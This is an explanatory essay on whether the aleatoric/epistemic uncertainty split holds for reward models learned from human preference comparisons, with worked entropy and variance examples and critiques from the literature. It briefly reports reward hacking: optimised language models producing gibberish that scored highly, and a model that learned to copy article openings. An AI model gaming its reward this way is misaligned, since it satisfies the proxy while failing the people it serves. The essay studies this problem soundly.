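# Is the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty coherent for learned human preferences?

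## How preferences are learned and how uncertainty about them is divided

Preference learning is the branch of machine learning that uses people's choices between options to infer what they want. Its most prominent use today is in training language models, such as those behind ChatGPT. People compare two answers to the same request, and a separate model learns to predict which one they will choose. Researchers commonly divide the uncertainty in these predictions into aleatoric uncertainty, which they attribute to variation in the human answers, and epistemic uncertainty, which they attribute to what the model has yet to learn. On the usual account, more data reduces only the epistemic part, so a developer who knows the size of each part can tell whether more answers are worth paying for.

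The division between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty came from engineering and general machine learning, where the varying outcome might be a sensor reading or a coin toss. When the outcome is a person's judgement, variation can have other sources, and a developer might not want to treat all of them as noise.

### From comparisons to a reward model

It is hard to write down what makes an answer good. *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (Gleave and Irving, 2022) gives the example of a summary, which has to be truthful but also has to leave things out, so whoever grades it must judge what matters most to the reader. Most people can pick the better of two summaries, even though few could turn that judgement into a rule.

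Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) builds on that ability. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the standard recipe, which OpenAI established with InstructGPT in 2022. Developers first train a language model on written examples until it answers requests instead of merely continuing the text. The model then produces two responses to a prompt, and a person marks the better one. Developers train a reward model on many thousands of these judgments (InstructGPT used 33,000 prompts). Finally, the language model writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. In 2026 the leading models go through many more stages than this, and a growing share of their training uses rewards that a program can check, such as whether a mathematical answer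 is right. Developers still use RLHF for qualities that are hard to check this way, such as style and tone.

A reward model is usually a language model with a small change at the end, so that it outputs a single score for a prompt and response together instead of a probability for each possible next word. People supply choices between responses rather than target scores, so the developer needs an assumption that links scores to choices.

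The standard assumption is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each option a positive strength and sets the chance of choosing A over B equal to A's share of the two strengths combined. Writing each strength as the exponential of a score r turns this into

P(A chosen over B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The result is a choice probability, the chance that a given comparison goes in favour of the first option. Equal scores give 0.5. A lead of 1 point gives A a 73% chance, a lead of 2.2 points 90%, and a lead of 5 points more than 99%.

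Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Each comparison incurs a penalty of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), which is 0.11 if the model gave the chosen response a 90% chance and 2.30 if it gave it 10%. If many people answer the same comparison and split evenly, a model that gives one response a 90% chance incurs each of these penalties half the time, for an average of 1.20. A model that scores the two responses equally incurs 0.69 every time, which is the lowest average possible. An even split therefore pushes the reward model towards equal scores, whatever the reason for the split.

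The formula's predictions depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 10 to the score of every response changes none of them, as Lambert points out. Because each response has just one score, the formula cannot represent a cycle in which people favour A over B, B over C, and C over A. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) criticises the formula for this limitation. The formula also does not specify who is choosing. The probability could describe one person who answers the same question many times, or a crowd whose members answer once each. In practice, developers pool many labellers' answers and fit one set of scores to all of them.

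What raters can report also depends on the form of the question. The basic interface asks them to choose one of two responses, so a rater who finds the two equally good still has to pick one. Some developers also let raters report a tie, an option described in *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of that field.

Once the reward model exists, it steers the language model through a trade-off. The algorithm looks for a language model that maximises

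average score − β × (divergence from the starting model).

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the old one's, and β sets how heavily that movement counts. In the exact solution to this problem, the odds of producing A rather than B equal the starting odds multiplied by exp((r(A) − r(B)) / β). With β at 0.1, a 0.2-point lead for A multiplies the odds by about seven, although it corresponds to only a 55–45 split among labellers. If the scores are equal, the odds don't change, so the starting model determines which response a user is likely to see.

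The β term is there because the reward model only approximates human judgement, and a strong optimiser will find responses that score well without being good. Gleave and Irving recall earlier experiments in which the optimised model wrote gibberish that earned a high reward. The score alone doesn't show when the reward model is uncertain, so researchers want to measure that uncertainty and know what kind it is.

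### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, explain the distinction by comparing a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word *kichwa* means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili may put both at 50–50. A dictionary would show that the word means head, but no amount of study would help anyone predict a fair coin toss with better than 50% accuracy. On this account, aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the outcome and is irreducible, while epistemic uncertainty comes from ignorance and is reducible. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in their survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, keep these definitions but add that the aleatoric part is irreducible only given a particular model of the observations, and that the split is a modelling convention.

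If someone has to decide immediately, the source of the uncertainty may not matter. Hüllermeier and Waegeman say the distinction is useful when a system can refuse to decide, wait or gather more information. Someone who has a dictionary should check it before betting on the meaning of *kichwa*, but has no similar reason to delay a bet on a coin toss.

A single probability cannot express the distinction, since the coin and the word both get 0.5. The usual remedy is a second-order distribution, which is a distribution over possible probabilities. For a coin known to be fair, all the weight is on 0.5, while for a coin of unknown bias it is spread over the range from 0 to 1. Both distributions average to 0.5, so reporting only the average loses the difference between the two coins. Hüllermeier and Waegeman borrow an everyday example of this difference, in which a weather forecaster may be very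 sure that the chance of rain is 50%, or may offer 20% as a best guess from little data.

For reward models, the most common way to get a second-order distribution is to train an ensemble, a set of models for the same task with something varied between them. Gleave and Irving copied one pre-trained language model, gave each copy a new final layer with random starting values, and trained each on its own random half of the comparisons. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of such methods from researchers at ETH Zurich, also covers a design that needs less compute, in which one language model supports several small networks that each produce a score. In both designs, the members' predictions should be similar where the data determine the answer, despite their different starting points, and should vary where the data leave it open.

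An ensemble approximates a Bayesian posterior, which would weight every possible setting of the network by how well it fits the data and how plausible it was beforehand. The approximation can be poor. Gleave and Irving tested their ensemble on data for which they knew the correct choice probabilities, because another model had generated all the labels. The spread among members was only weakly related to the actual error, with a rank correlation of 0.36 at best. They suspected that the members, which all started from a single pre-trained model, were too alike for their predictions to differ where they should. The formulas below take the second-order distribution as given, so any error in it carries over into their results.

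### Two ways to split the total

An ensemble of M reward models predicts whether a person will choose A or B in one comparison. Member m gives A the probability p(m), and the ensemble's prediction is the average of these probabilities, q. Let Y be the person's next answer, 1 for A and 0 for B. The total uncertainty about Y is then the uncertainty of a coin with bias q. *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues, 2017) derived two ways to divide that total, and both have become standard.

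One of them uses entropy, which measures in bits how unpredictable an outcome is. For a choice between two options it is

h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

Entropy is 1 bit at p = 0.5, falls to 0 when the outcome is certain, and is 0.47 at either 0.9 or 0.1. The total is h(q). Now imagine that somebody reveals which member of the ensemble is right. The remaining uncertainty is that member's own, h(p(m)). Since nobody knows in advance which member it will be, Depeweg and colleagues take the average of h(p(m)) over the members and call it aleatoric. What the revelation removed, on average, is the epistemic part:

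h(q) = [average of h(p(m))] + [h(q) − average of h(p(m))].

The last bracket is the mutual information between the answer and the identity of the correct member. It can never be negative because the graph of h is an arch, and the average height of points on an arch never exceeds the arch's height at their average position. Mutual information is also symmetric, so if knowing the correct member would give us 0.5 bits about the next answer, the next answer should give us 0.5 bits about which member is correct. This is why Depeweg and colleagues recommend collecting labels where the epistemic term is largest.

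The other split uses variance. For an outcome that is either 0 or 1, the variance is q(1 − q), or q − q². Let s be the average of the squared predictions p(m)². Adding and subtracting s gives

q − q² = (q − s) + (s − q²).

The term q − s, called aleatoric, is the average over members of p(m)(1 − p(m)), the variance of the answer under member m's prediction. The term s − q², called epistemic, is the variance of the members' predictions. The identity is the law of total variance.

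Suppose an ensemble has two members, one predicting 0.9 and the other 0.1. The average is 0.5, so the total entropy is 1 bit. Each member has an entropy of 0.47 bits, which leaves 0.53 bits as epistemic. For the variance, s = (0.81 + 0.01) / 2 = 0.41, so the aleatoric part is 0.5 − 0.41 = 0.09 and the epistemic part is 0.41 − 0.25 = 0.16. The same steps give the other rows.

| Members' predictions | Entropy in bits: total = aleatoric + epistemic | Variance: total = aleatoric + epistemic |
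|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 1.00 = 0.47 + 0.53 | 0.25 = 0.09 + 0.16 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 1.00 = 0.97 + 0.03 | 0.25 = 0.24 + 0.01 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1.00 = 1.00 + 0.00 | 0.25 = 0.25 + 0.00 |
| 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.47 = 0.47 + 0.00 | 0.09 = 0.09 + 0.00 |

In the first three rows, the ensemble predicts 0.5 overall and the totals are identical. As the members' predictions converge, the uncertainty goes from being labeled mostly epistemic to entirely aleatoric. When both members predict 0.5, both formulas give zero epistemic uncertainty.

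Both splits assign more epistemic uncertainty to the same row, but they differ on its share of the total. For the pair 0.9 and 0.1, epistemic uncertainty is 53% of the entropy and 64% of the variance. Software often estimates a spread by dividing by M − 1 instead of M, as *RewardUQ* does for scores. Here that would raise the epistemic part of the variance from 0.16 to 0.32, which is more than the total variance. This doesn't matter if an engineer only wants to rank comparisons by disagreement, but dividing by M is necessary for the parts to add up to the total.

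Critics have objected to both formulas as measures of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, but the identities themselves are sound. Both use only the members' predicted probabilities, so neither takes into account why a person might choose A on one occasion and B on another.

### Noise in the answer and noise in the score

The table gives the variance of an answer, which is either 0 or 1. Papers on reward models often report the variance of a score instead, and the two variances can differ greatly.

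If one member of a two-member ensemble gives both responses 1 point and the other gives both 11, each predicts a choice probability of exactly 0.5, so both formulas return an epistemic uncertainty of zero. But the members differ by 10 points on the score of A. This difference is meaningless, because the Bradley–Terry model doesn't fix the zero point of the scale, yet it can distort uncertainty estimates based on individual scores. *RewardUQ* builds an interval around each score from the members' spread, then computes the largest and smallest leads of A over B that the intervals allow. With intervals of one standard deviation either side of the mean, the lead could be anywhere between about −14 and +14, and the choice probability anywhere between practically 0 and practically 1. For its ensembles, *RewardUQ* adds a term to the training penalty that pulls the two scores in each pair towards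 a sum of zero, which keeps the members' scales from drifting apart.

Large score differences cause a milder version of the same mismatch. If one member puts A ahead by 5 points and another by 10, their leads differ by a factor of two, but their choice probabilities are 0.993 and 0.99995. Someone predicting the next answer can ignore the disagreement about the lead, but it is large for someone using the score in optimisation.

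*RewardUQ* distinguishes two statistical models, which differ in whether the score itself is noisy. In the common one, each response has a fixed score and only the person's answer is random, with A chosen over B with probability σ(r(A) − r(B)). All the aleatoric uncertainty is then in the answer, and any uncertainty about the reward model's scores is epistemic.

In the alternative, each response's score is drawn at random from a bell curve with its own mean and width before the coin toss. The extra noise flattens the logistic curve. A lead of 2.2 points normally gives a choice probability of 0.9, but if the lead also fluctuates with a standard deviation of 4 points, the probability falls to about 0.7. It approaches 0.5 as the noise grows. Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024) take this kind of view in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model*. Each of their models outputs a mean and a variance for the score,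 and they call the variance aleatoric and the disagreement among several such models epistemic.

So "the variance of the reward" is epistemic in one paper and aleatoric in another, and neither is wrong. The first paper treats the score as fixed and measures how much several models' estimates of it differ. The second measures the spread of scores that a single model predicts. The label depends on a prior decision about where chance enters, which a record of choices doesn't specify.

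### A comparison that splits evenly

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that their father died a few weeks ago, after doctors missed his illness for months, and asks whether an earlier diagnosis would have saved him. Based on the facts in the message, it very probably would have. Response A plainly says yes and explains why. Response B comforts the user but stays vague on the question. A hundred people choose the better response, and fifty choose A while fifty choose B. Most preference datasets contain far fewer judgments for any one comparison.

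A statistician who started by treating every choice probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely would now have a second-order distribution centred on 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.05. The variance split gives a total of 0.25, of which about 0.248 is aleatoric and 0.002 epistemic. The entropy split classes about 0.993 of the 1 bit total as aleatoric. Nine hundred more answers in the same proportion would cut the epistemic variance to a tenth and barely change the aleatoric part. On the usual reading, almost nothing is left to learn about this comparison. The reward model should score the responses equally, and the language model should keep producing each as often as before.

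Several quite different things could lie behind the fifty–fifty count.

Perhaps the labellers, short of time and paid by the task, skimmed both responses and clicked on one more or less at random. Each person's choice probability would then be about 0.5, and the count would carry no information about honesty or grief. But hurried labellers don't always choose at random. Gleave and Irving describe an earlier project, with 60,000 comparisons of summaries, whose model learned simply to copy the opening sentences of each article. The project's researchers blamed time pressure, which had led labellers to favour copied text as a quick guide to accuracy. A shortcut of that kind would have produced a lopsided count here. Careless labelling would produce an even count only if the clicks were truly random or the shortcuts happened to cancel out.

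The hundred people may instead belong to two groups with settled and opposite views. Half think a direct question deserves a direct answer, especially when the person asking has a right to know. The other half think a grieving person needs comfort first and that a blunt yes is cruel. Each person's choice probability is then close to 0 or 1, and 0.5 is only the average across the two groups.

It is also possible that every labeller holds both values. Each thinks that honesty and kindness both matter here, sees that A does better on one and B on the other, and cannot say which should count for more. The interface requires a choice, so something slight may decide which one they pick. Careful thought does not remove the difficulty, and these labellers may have spent longer on the question than anybody else, but their answers look the same in the record as careless ones.

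Finally, the labellers may agree about values but lack a fact about the user. Some read the message as a request for information, perhaps from someone deciding whether to file a complaint against the hospital. Others read it as a plea for reassurance from someone who blames themselves for not pushing the doctors harder. One more sentence from the user might have led nearly all hundred labellers to choose the same response, though which one would depend on what the user added.

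A real count could well mix all of these. A reward model trained only on the hundred choices receives the same data whatever the mixture, so its scores and both of its uncertainty splits are also the same.

Work that applies the division to reward models generally treats human disagreement as aleatoric, but describes it in different ways. Lou and colleagues write of the stochasticity of human preferences, a term that for them covers both differences between people and changes within one person. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) refers to the variability of human annotations, and a survey, *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (2026), to "the intrinsic ambiguity in human data". Stochasticity fits careless clicking well but settled opposition badly, because a person who would choose A every time is not choosing at random. Variability fits any uneven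 record, because it describes the answers without explaining them. Ambiguity fits the missing fact, but the textbook example of epistemic uncertainty, the meaning of *kichwa*, is also a missing fact, which a dictionary supplies. None of these terms obviously fits a labeller who has thought the matter through and still finds that neither value outweighs the other. It is therefore unclear whether the labels "aleatoric" and "epistemic", which researchers explain with coins and dictionaries, can sort these four explanations at all.

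## Objections to the entropy and variance measures

Critics have objected to both splits even for coin tosses, photographs and trivia questions, where values play no part. Some objections are to the formulas. Others are to the ensembles or posteriors that generate the predictions used in the formulas, and a better ensemble might resolve those.

### Disagreement and ignorance

Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, accept the mathematics of the entropy split but argue that mutual information measures conflict between hypotheses, which is a different thing from lack of knowledge. They begin with properties, or axioms, that they think any measure ought to have. For a choice between two responses, where a belief is a second-order distribution over the choice probability, the axioms come to this:

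- A0: Total, aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are never negative.
- A1: Epistemic uncertainty is zero when the belief puts all its weight on one probability.
- A2: Epistemic and total uncertainty are largest when the belief is uniform, with every probability from 0 to 1 equally likely.
- A3: Spreading a belief out around the same mean raises epistemic and total uncertainty (the strict version) or at least doesn't lower them (the weak version).
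- A4: Moving a belief closer to 0.5 without changing its shape raises aleatoric and total uncertainty, or at least doesn't lower them.
- A5: Moving a belief without changing its spread leaves epistemic uncertainty as it was.

Their main example compares two learners. The first gives probability 1/2 to a choice probability of 0 and 1/2 to a choice probability of 1, so it predicts that everybody would choose the same response but not which one. The second has a uniform belief over choice probabilities from 0 to 1. Both predict 0.5, so each has 1 bit of total uncertainty. Learning the true choice probability would remove all of the first learner's uncertainty about the next answer, so its mutual information is the full 1 bit. For the second learner, the average of h(p) is 1/(2 ln 2), or about 0.72 bits, which leaves about 0.28 bits of mutual information.

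| Belief about the choice probability | Entropy in bits: total = aleatoric + epistemic | Variance: total = aleatoric + epistemic |
|---|---|---|
| Half on 0, half on 1 | 1.00 = 0.00 + 1.00 | 1/4 = 0 + 1/4 |
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | 1.00 = 0.72 + 0.28 | 1/4 = 1/6 + 1/12 |

The first learner has ruled out all but two possibilities and the second has ruled out none, yet the first has more than three times as much "epistemic" uncertainty, which violates A2.

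Variance ranks the two learners in the same order, 1/4 against 1/12, so switching formulas doesn't help, though later work sometimes suggests that it does. For example, Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2026), in *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms*, list three failings of mutual information (under A2, A3 and A5) and write that the variance split does not suffer from them. The theorem in *Second-Order Uncertainty Quantification* (2024), which introduced variance measures of this kind for classification, covers A0, A1, A3, A4, A5 and two further axioms, but not A2, which the table shows it could not include.

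The variance measure does satisfy A5, unlike mutual information. Suppose two reward models in an ensemble predict 0.4 and 0.6 for one comparison, and 0.75 and 0.95 for another. The variance of the predictions is 0.01 both times, but mutual information is 0.03 bits for the first pair and 0.06 for the second. Whether this difference is a defect in mutual information depends on how the developer scores mistakes. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) derives the variance measure from squared error and mutual information from a logarithmic penalty, and treats the axioms as constraints on the choice of penalty. Reward models are trained with a logarithmic penalty, which penalizes a gap of 0.2 more near certainty than near 0.5, so the second disagreement is larger on that scale.

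The objection that mutual information violates A3 looks mistaken. Spreading a belief out around the same mean leaves h(q) unchanged and lowers the average of h(p), because h is concave. Mutual information is the difference between them, so it must rise. Wimmer and colleagues' example moves from a belief divided between 0.45 and 0.95 to the uniform belief. This shifts the mean from 0.7 to 0.5, so A3 doesn't apply, and mutual information still rises, from 0.24 to 0.28 bits. *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) supports this conclusion with a theorem that a related entropy measure, which for two options is twice the mutual information, satisfies the strict version of A3.

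A2 and the strict A3 also contradict each other. If we start with the uniform belief and replace each probability p with a gamble that yields 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, we get a belief split evenly between 0 and 1. Each gamble has mean p, so this is a spread of the kind A3 describes. Under the strict A3, the two-point belief must therefore have more epistemic uncertainty than the uniform one, which A2 rules out. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) reports that no single measure satisfies all the axioms it considers, and the conflict between these two is enough to explain why. Anyone who makes the objection has to give up the strict A3, which is at least as natural a requirement as A2.

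The best defence of mutual information is that its users wanted to measure disagreement. *Test Distribution-Aware Active Learning* (2021) traces the history. In 1956 the statistician Dennis Lindley proposed choosing experiments by their expected information gain. In 2011 Neil Houlsby and colleagues recast the same quantity as disagreement between predictions and called it BALD (Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement). BALD selects cases where hypotheses make confident but conflicting predictions, because a single label can then rule out some of the hypotheses. *Causal Preference Elicitation* (2026) uses it this way to decide which questions about cause and effect to ask a human expert.

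The mutual information used in BALD measures how much a learner can expect to learn from the next answer, not how much it has left to learn in the long run. The first learner gains 1 bit from one answer and then has nothing more to learn. The second gains only 0.28 bits on average from the same answer but would gain about 2.7 bits from a hundred answers, so it has much more left to learn. Wimmer and colleagues themselves note that Houlsby's group proposed the measure for choosing data. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether a measure designed for that purpose should be called "epistemic uncertainty".

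For a reward model, whether this is a problem depends on what the measure is used for. A developer with money for one more label should prefer the comparison on which the ensemble's predictions are split between 0 and 1. A developer who wants to know whether any data support a score should not take a low epistemic term as reassurance. The aleatoric share of the total is especially risky to rely on. With a uniform belief and no answers, the entropy split already attributes 72% of the uncertainty to noise, and the variance split attributes two thirds. After a hundred evenly divided answers, the entropy figure is above 99%. Both cases look like mostly noise, although in the first nobody has been asked. The size of the epistemic term distinguishes them better, since it is 0.28 bits with no answers and 0.007 bits after a hundred.

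Wimmer and colleagues argue against treating total uncertainty as the sum of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. They say total and epistemic uncertainty should both be at their maximum when learning starts. If both use the same scale, the aleatoric part must then be zero, even when the outcome is noisy. They tested the additive measures on image classifiers trained on between 1% and 100% of the data. By their reasoning, the aleatoric estimate should rise towards its true value as the training data increases, but in three of four cases it started high and fell. In another test, they shrank images of handwritten digits to 3 by 3 pixels. Accuracy fell sharply, and one ensemble's epistemic estimate hardly changed.

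A Bayesian can reply that the aleatoric term is the average noise over all the hypotheses the learner still takes seriously, not a measurement of the true noise, so it can start too high as easily as too low. That is a fair defence of the formula, but not of the usual description of the term as irreducible. If more data can cut the term from 0.72 bits to almost nothing, as it would for a comparison on which everyone turns out to agree, a developer can't use the term to decide when to stop collecting data.

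### Estimates that rise and fall together

If the two parts measure different things, some cases should score high on one and low on the other. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) reimplemented nineteen methods of estimating uncertainty and tested them mostly on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Twelve of the methods produce a second-order distribution, and for these they used the entropy split to rank the test images by each part. Images that scored high on one part tended to score high on the other. The rank correlation between the two was between 0.78 and 0.99 for all twelve methods on ImageNet, and at least 0.93 for eleven of them on CIFAR-10, a set of much smaller pictures.

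Some correlation between the aleatoric and epistemic parts is expected, because neither can exceed the total, so both must be small wherever the ensemble confidently expects one outcome. The variance split links them more strongly. If an ideal statistician starts from a uniform prior and receives n answers to every comparison, the epistemic variance for each comparison is exactly 1/(n + 2) of the aleatoric variance, because probabilities near one half take more answers to estimate than those near 0 or 1. The rank correlation would then be 1 even though both estimates were correct. This link doesn't explain the headline figures, however, because under the entropy split the same statistician's epistemic term is nearly constant, at roughly 0.7/n bits.

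Mucsányi and colleagues also estimated how much of the correlation comes from the data. ImageNet has fewer ambiguous images than clear ones, so a model trains on fewer of them, and the two kinds of uncertainty should be somewhat correlated. They put that correlation at 0.45 at most. They also found two estimators with a correlation of only 0.15. One was the entropy of an ordinary classifier's prediction. The other measured how far an image's internal representation lies from those typical of each class, which is unrelated to how much human annotators disagree. This second estimator detected unfamiliar images better than any other method, but probably just because it was the only one trained on the severity of image corruption used in the test. Its lead disappeared when the corruption became slightly more severe. Still, the pair shows that the data allow the two estimates to be only weakly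 correlated.

*The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2025) examines more directly whether the epistemic estimate tracks how wrong a model is. It assumes that each question has a true distribution of answers, p\*. It defines aleatoric uncertainty as the entropy of p\*, and epistemic uncertainty as the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the model's prediction p from p\*, which is zero only when the two match.

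When a question has one right answer, the usual estimates, entropy and mutual information, provably work reasonably well. In that case p\* puts all its probability on the right answer, so a model that spreads its prediction over several answers can't be giving the right one a high probability. High entropy therefore guarantees a large error. High mutual information does too, because it can never exceed the entropy of the averaged prediction. The converse, that a low estimate means a small error, holds only probabilistically, because a model can be confidently wrong. But a model that is accurate on average can't be confidently wrong very often.

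The guarantee no longer holds when there are several valid answers. A prediction of 0.5 is perfect if people split evenly and wrong by 1 bit if they all choose the same response, and the prediction alone can't distinguish these cases. An ensemble doesn't solve the problem. Suppose one reward model gives A a probability of 1, another gives it 0, and labellers split evenly. Mutual information is then at its maximum of 1 bit, even though the averaged prediction is exactly right.

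To test this, Tomov and colleagues needed questions with known answer distributions. They took questions from the existing datasets MAQA (468) and AmbigQA (2,553), and estimated p\* by counting how often English Wikipedia states each answer. For a question asking for a princess in the film *Frozen*, 188 mentions of Elsa and 91 of Anna gave probabilities of 67% and 33%. They then scored each uncertainty estimator by how often it correctly ranked two questions by the size of the model's error. Guessing would score 0.5. Mutual information across an ensemble of three language models scored 0.85 to 0.87 on TriviaQA, where each question has a single answer, but 0.50 to 0.51 on MAQA and 0.58 to 0.60 on AmbigQA. Other kinds of estimator also did poorly on the two ambiguous datasets, scoring at most 0.67, and many ranked the errors backwards on the most ambiguous questions.

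These results could mean that current methods estimate the two quantities badly, or that there aren't two well-defined quantities to estimate. One reason to favour the first explanation is that mutual information equals the average divergence between the ensemble members' predictions and their combined prediction. If the true answer distribution were drawn at random from the members' predictions, mutual information would therefore equal the average of the error that Tomov and colleagues measure. The ensemble in which one member predicts 1 and the other 0 is consistent with this, because its combined prediction can be right by luck even when its uncertainty is justified. Luck is a less likely explanation for a score near 0.5 over hundreds of questions, which suggests that the three language models were a poor sample of what the answer distributions might have been.

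Other evidence suggests that the problem lies in estimation. *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) handles ambiguous questions by generating possible clarifications. When methods answer each clarified question and measure how much the answers vary, their aleatoric estimates correlate substantially with the epistemic ones, because answers also vary when the model lacks the knowledge to answer. Estimating aleatoric uncertainty from the clarifications alone consistently lowered that correlation. The pattern across datasets also changes with the method. Grünefeld and colleagues estimate epistemic uncertainty from how sensitive a prediction is to small changes in the network. On TriviaQA, where the ensemble had done best, their estimate fell to near chance at predicting which answers were correct.

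But before any of these experiments can test the distinction, someone has to decide what the model should predict, and that choice is debatable. The Wikipedia counts imply that a model should answer "Anna" a third of the time, but it isn't obvious that a model which always answers "Elsa" has made an error. Tomov and colleagues reserve "aleatoric" for ambiguity that no clarification would remove, whereas *From Answers to Interpretations* uses the word for questions that admit several clarifications. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) attributes such inconsistencies to researchers being interested in more quantities than two terms can distinguish. Because the experiments' results depend on these choices, they don't refute the distinction.

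This is a serious limitation for preferences. Mucsányi and colleagues use disagreement between human annotators as their ground truth for aleatoric uncertainty. For photographs, disagreement is a reasonable proxy for how blurry or cluttered the picture is. But the same ground truth would make the fifty–fifty split on the comparison about the father's diagnosis aleatoric by definition, whether the labellers had clicked carelessly or held opposite views. The fall from 0.85 to about 0.5 also means that a developer who checks an ensemble's epistemic estimates on comparisons where nearly all labellers agree learns very little about how those estimates behave where labellers disagree.

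### Errors that every member shares

Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) argue in *Position* that estimates of epistemic uncertainty are incomplete. They start from a standard result in statistics that divides a model's expected error into noise, variance and bias. Noise is the variation in the outcome. Variance is how much the model would change with a different sample of data or random start. Bias is the distance between the truth and the average of all those possible models. Bias belongs with epistemic uncertainty because more data or a better model can reduce it, but an ensemble shows only how its members differ, so it cannot reveal an error they share.

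The hidden error can also be counted as aleatoric uncertainty. Jiménez and colleagues trained an ensemble on artificial data whose true curve oscillates rapidly on the left, with almost no noise, and runs smoothly on the right, with a lot of noise. Each network predicted a value and a noise level. On the left, all the networks smoothed over the oscillations in much the same way, because the techniques that prevent overfitting favour simple curves. Their noise estimates then included their own prediction errors. As a result, the ensemble reported high aleatoric and low epistemic uncertainty on the left, where the opposite was true.

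The same thing can happen in a reward model, with no approximation. Suppose people choose A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time and C over A 90% of the time. A Bradley–Terry model can't represent this cycle, so its best fit gives all three the same score and predicts 0.5 for every pair. Every member of an ensemble will make this prediction, however many members there are and however much data they receive. The entropy split then gives 1 bit of aleatoric uncertainty and 0 bits of epistemic uncertainty. The real noise is only 0.47 bits. The other 0.53 bits come from the form of the model, and a more flexible model could remove them.

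Ensembles don't capture all the variance either. If the members train on the same data from different random starts, their disagreement shows how much the result depends on the start, but not how much it would change with other data. Jiménez and colleagues measured both effects by training models on 20 separate artificial datasets with 10 random starts each, and an ordinary ensemble of 10 gave an estimate well below the combined variance. The estimate was still too low when each member trained on a different resample of the data, a method similar to the random halves that Gleave and Irving used for their reward models.

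The paper recommends treating an epistemic estimate as a lower bound, checking for bias separately on held-out data, and using several methods together. Disagreement among the members of a reward model ensemble is a useful warning, but agreement shows only that one source of error is small. Checking for bias on held-out data is harder with preferences than with measurements. On the cycle, a prediction of 0.5 incurs a penalty of 0.69 per answer, the same as if people were choosing at random. Several answers to the same comparison would expose the error, but most datasets record only one or two.

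### Training a model to report its own uncertainty

The spread of an ensemble results from how engineers set up its members, so an alternative is to train one network to output a second-order distribution directly. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) examined methods that do this by minimising a penalty on observed outcomes. Such a penalty works for ordinary probabilities because a learner does best on average by predicting the true probability. They asked whether any such penalty also gives the learner an incentive to express the right amount of doubt about that probability.

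The simplest proposal averages the ordinary penalty over the belief that the network outputs. Consider a fair coin and the logarithmic penalty used for reward models. A learner that puts all its belief on a heads probability of 0.5 has a penalty of 0.69 on each toss, while a learner with a uniform belief makes the same overall prediction but has an average penalty of 1.00. Spreading out the belief only increases the penalty, so the penalty is lowest when the learner is completely certain of the observed frequency, however few tosses there have been. After a single toss that lands heads, for example, the learner that minimises this penalty is certain that the coin always lands heads.

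Several methods therefore add a penalty for moving away from a uniform belief, with a weight λ that the developer chooses. Bengs and colleagues prove that the fitted belief is still a single point if λ is too small, and that it doesn't narrow down to the truth as data accumulate if λ is too large. In their simulations with a fair coin, the width of the belief depended heavily on λ. They measured width in bits, from 0 for a single point to 9.97 for a uniform belief. After ten tosses, the width was 0 with λ at 0.00001 and 9.96 with λ at 10. After 100,000 tosses, the widths were 0 and 4.87. The results were almost the same for a coin that lands heads 5% of the time, although its tosses are much less noisy.

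The proofs don't rule out intermediate values of λ that avoid both failures. They also don't apply to exact Bayesian updating, where the laws of probability determine how fast a belief narrows once someone has chosen a prior, or to ordinary ensembles, where each member only learns to predict outcomes. But training doesn't reward an ensemble for having the right amount of spread, which depends on the random starts and on how the engineer divides the data. Bengs and colleagues trace the difficulty to the feedback. Outcomes can correct a probability, but there is no observable "true" doubt to correct a belief about probabilities. If a single reward model reports a confidence in each choice probability, a developer should ask how that number was produced and whether a different λ would have changed it.

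### Checking the spread against outcomes

A developer may be able to test for a faithful spread after training, even if training can't guarantee one. Hoarau (2026) offers such a test in *Can We Trust Our Models?*, as a complement to the argument about bias. Ordinary calibration requires that when a model predicts 70%, the event happens 70% of the time. Epistemic calibration requires this separately for each group of cases on which the members make the same set of predictions.

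Suppose that on some comparisons the two members of a reward-model ensemble give the first response a 0.9 and a 0.1 probability of winning, and on an equal number of others both give it 0.5. The average is 0.5 in both groups. If the first response wins 60% of the time in one group and 40% in the other, it wins half of all the comparisons, and the ensemble passes the ordinary test. It fails the stricter one because the win rates differ between the groups, which shows that the pattern of disagreement contained information missing from the average. Hoarau proves that in an epistemically calibrated model, the spread doesn't help to predict the outcome once the average is known.

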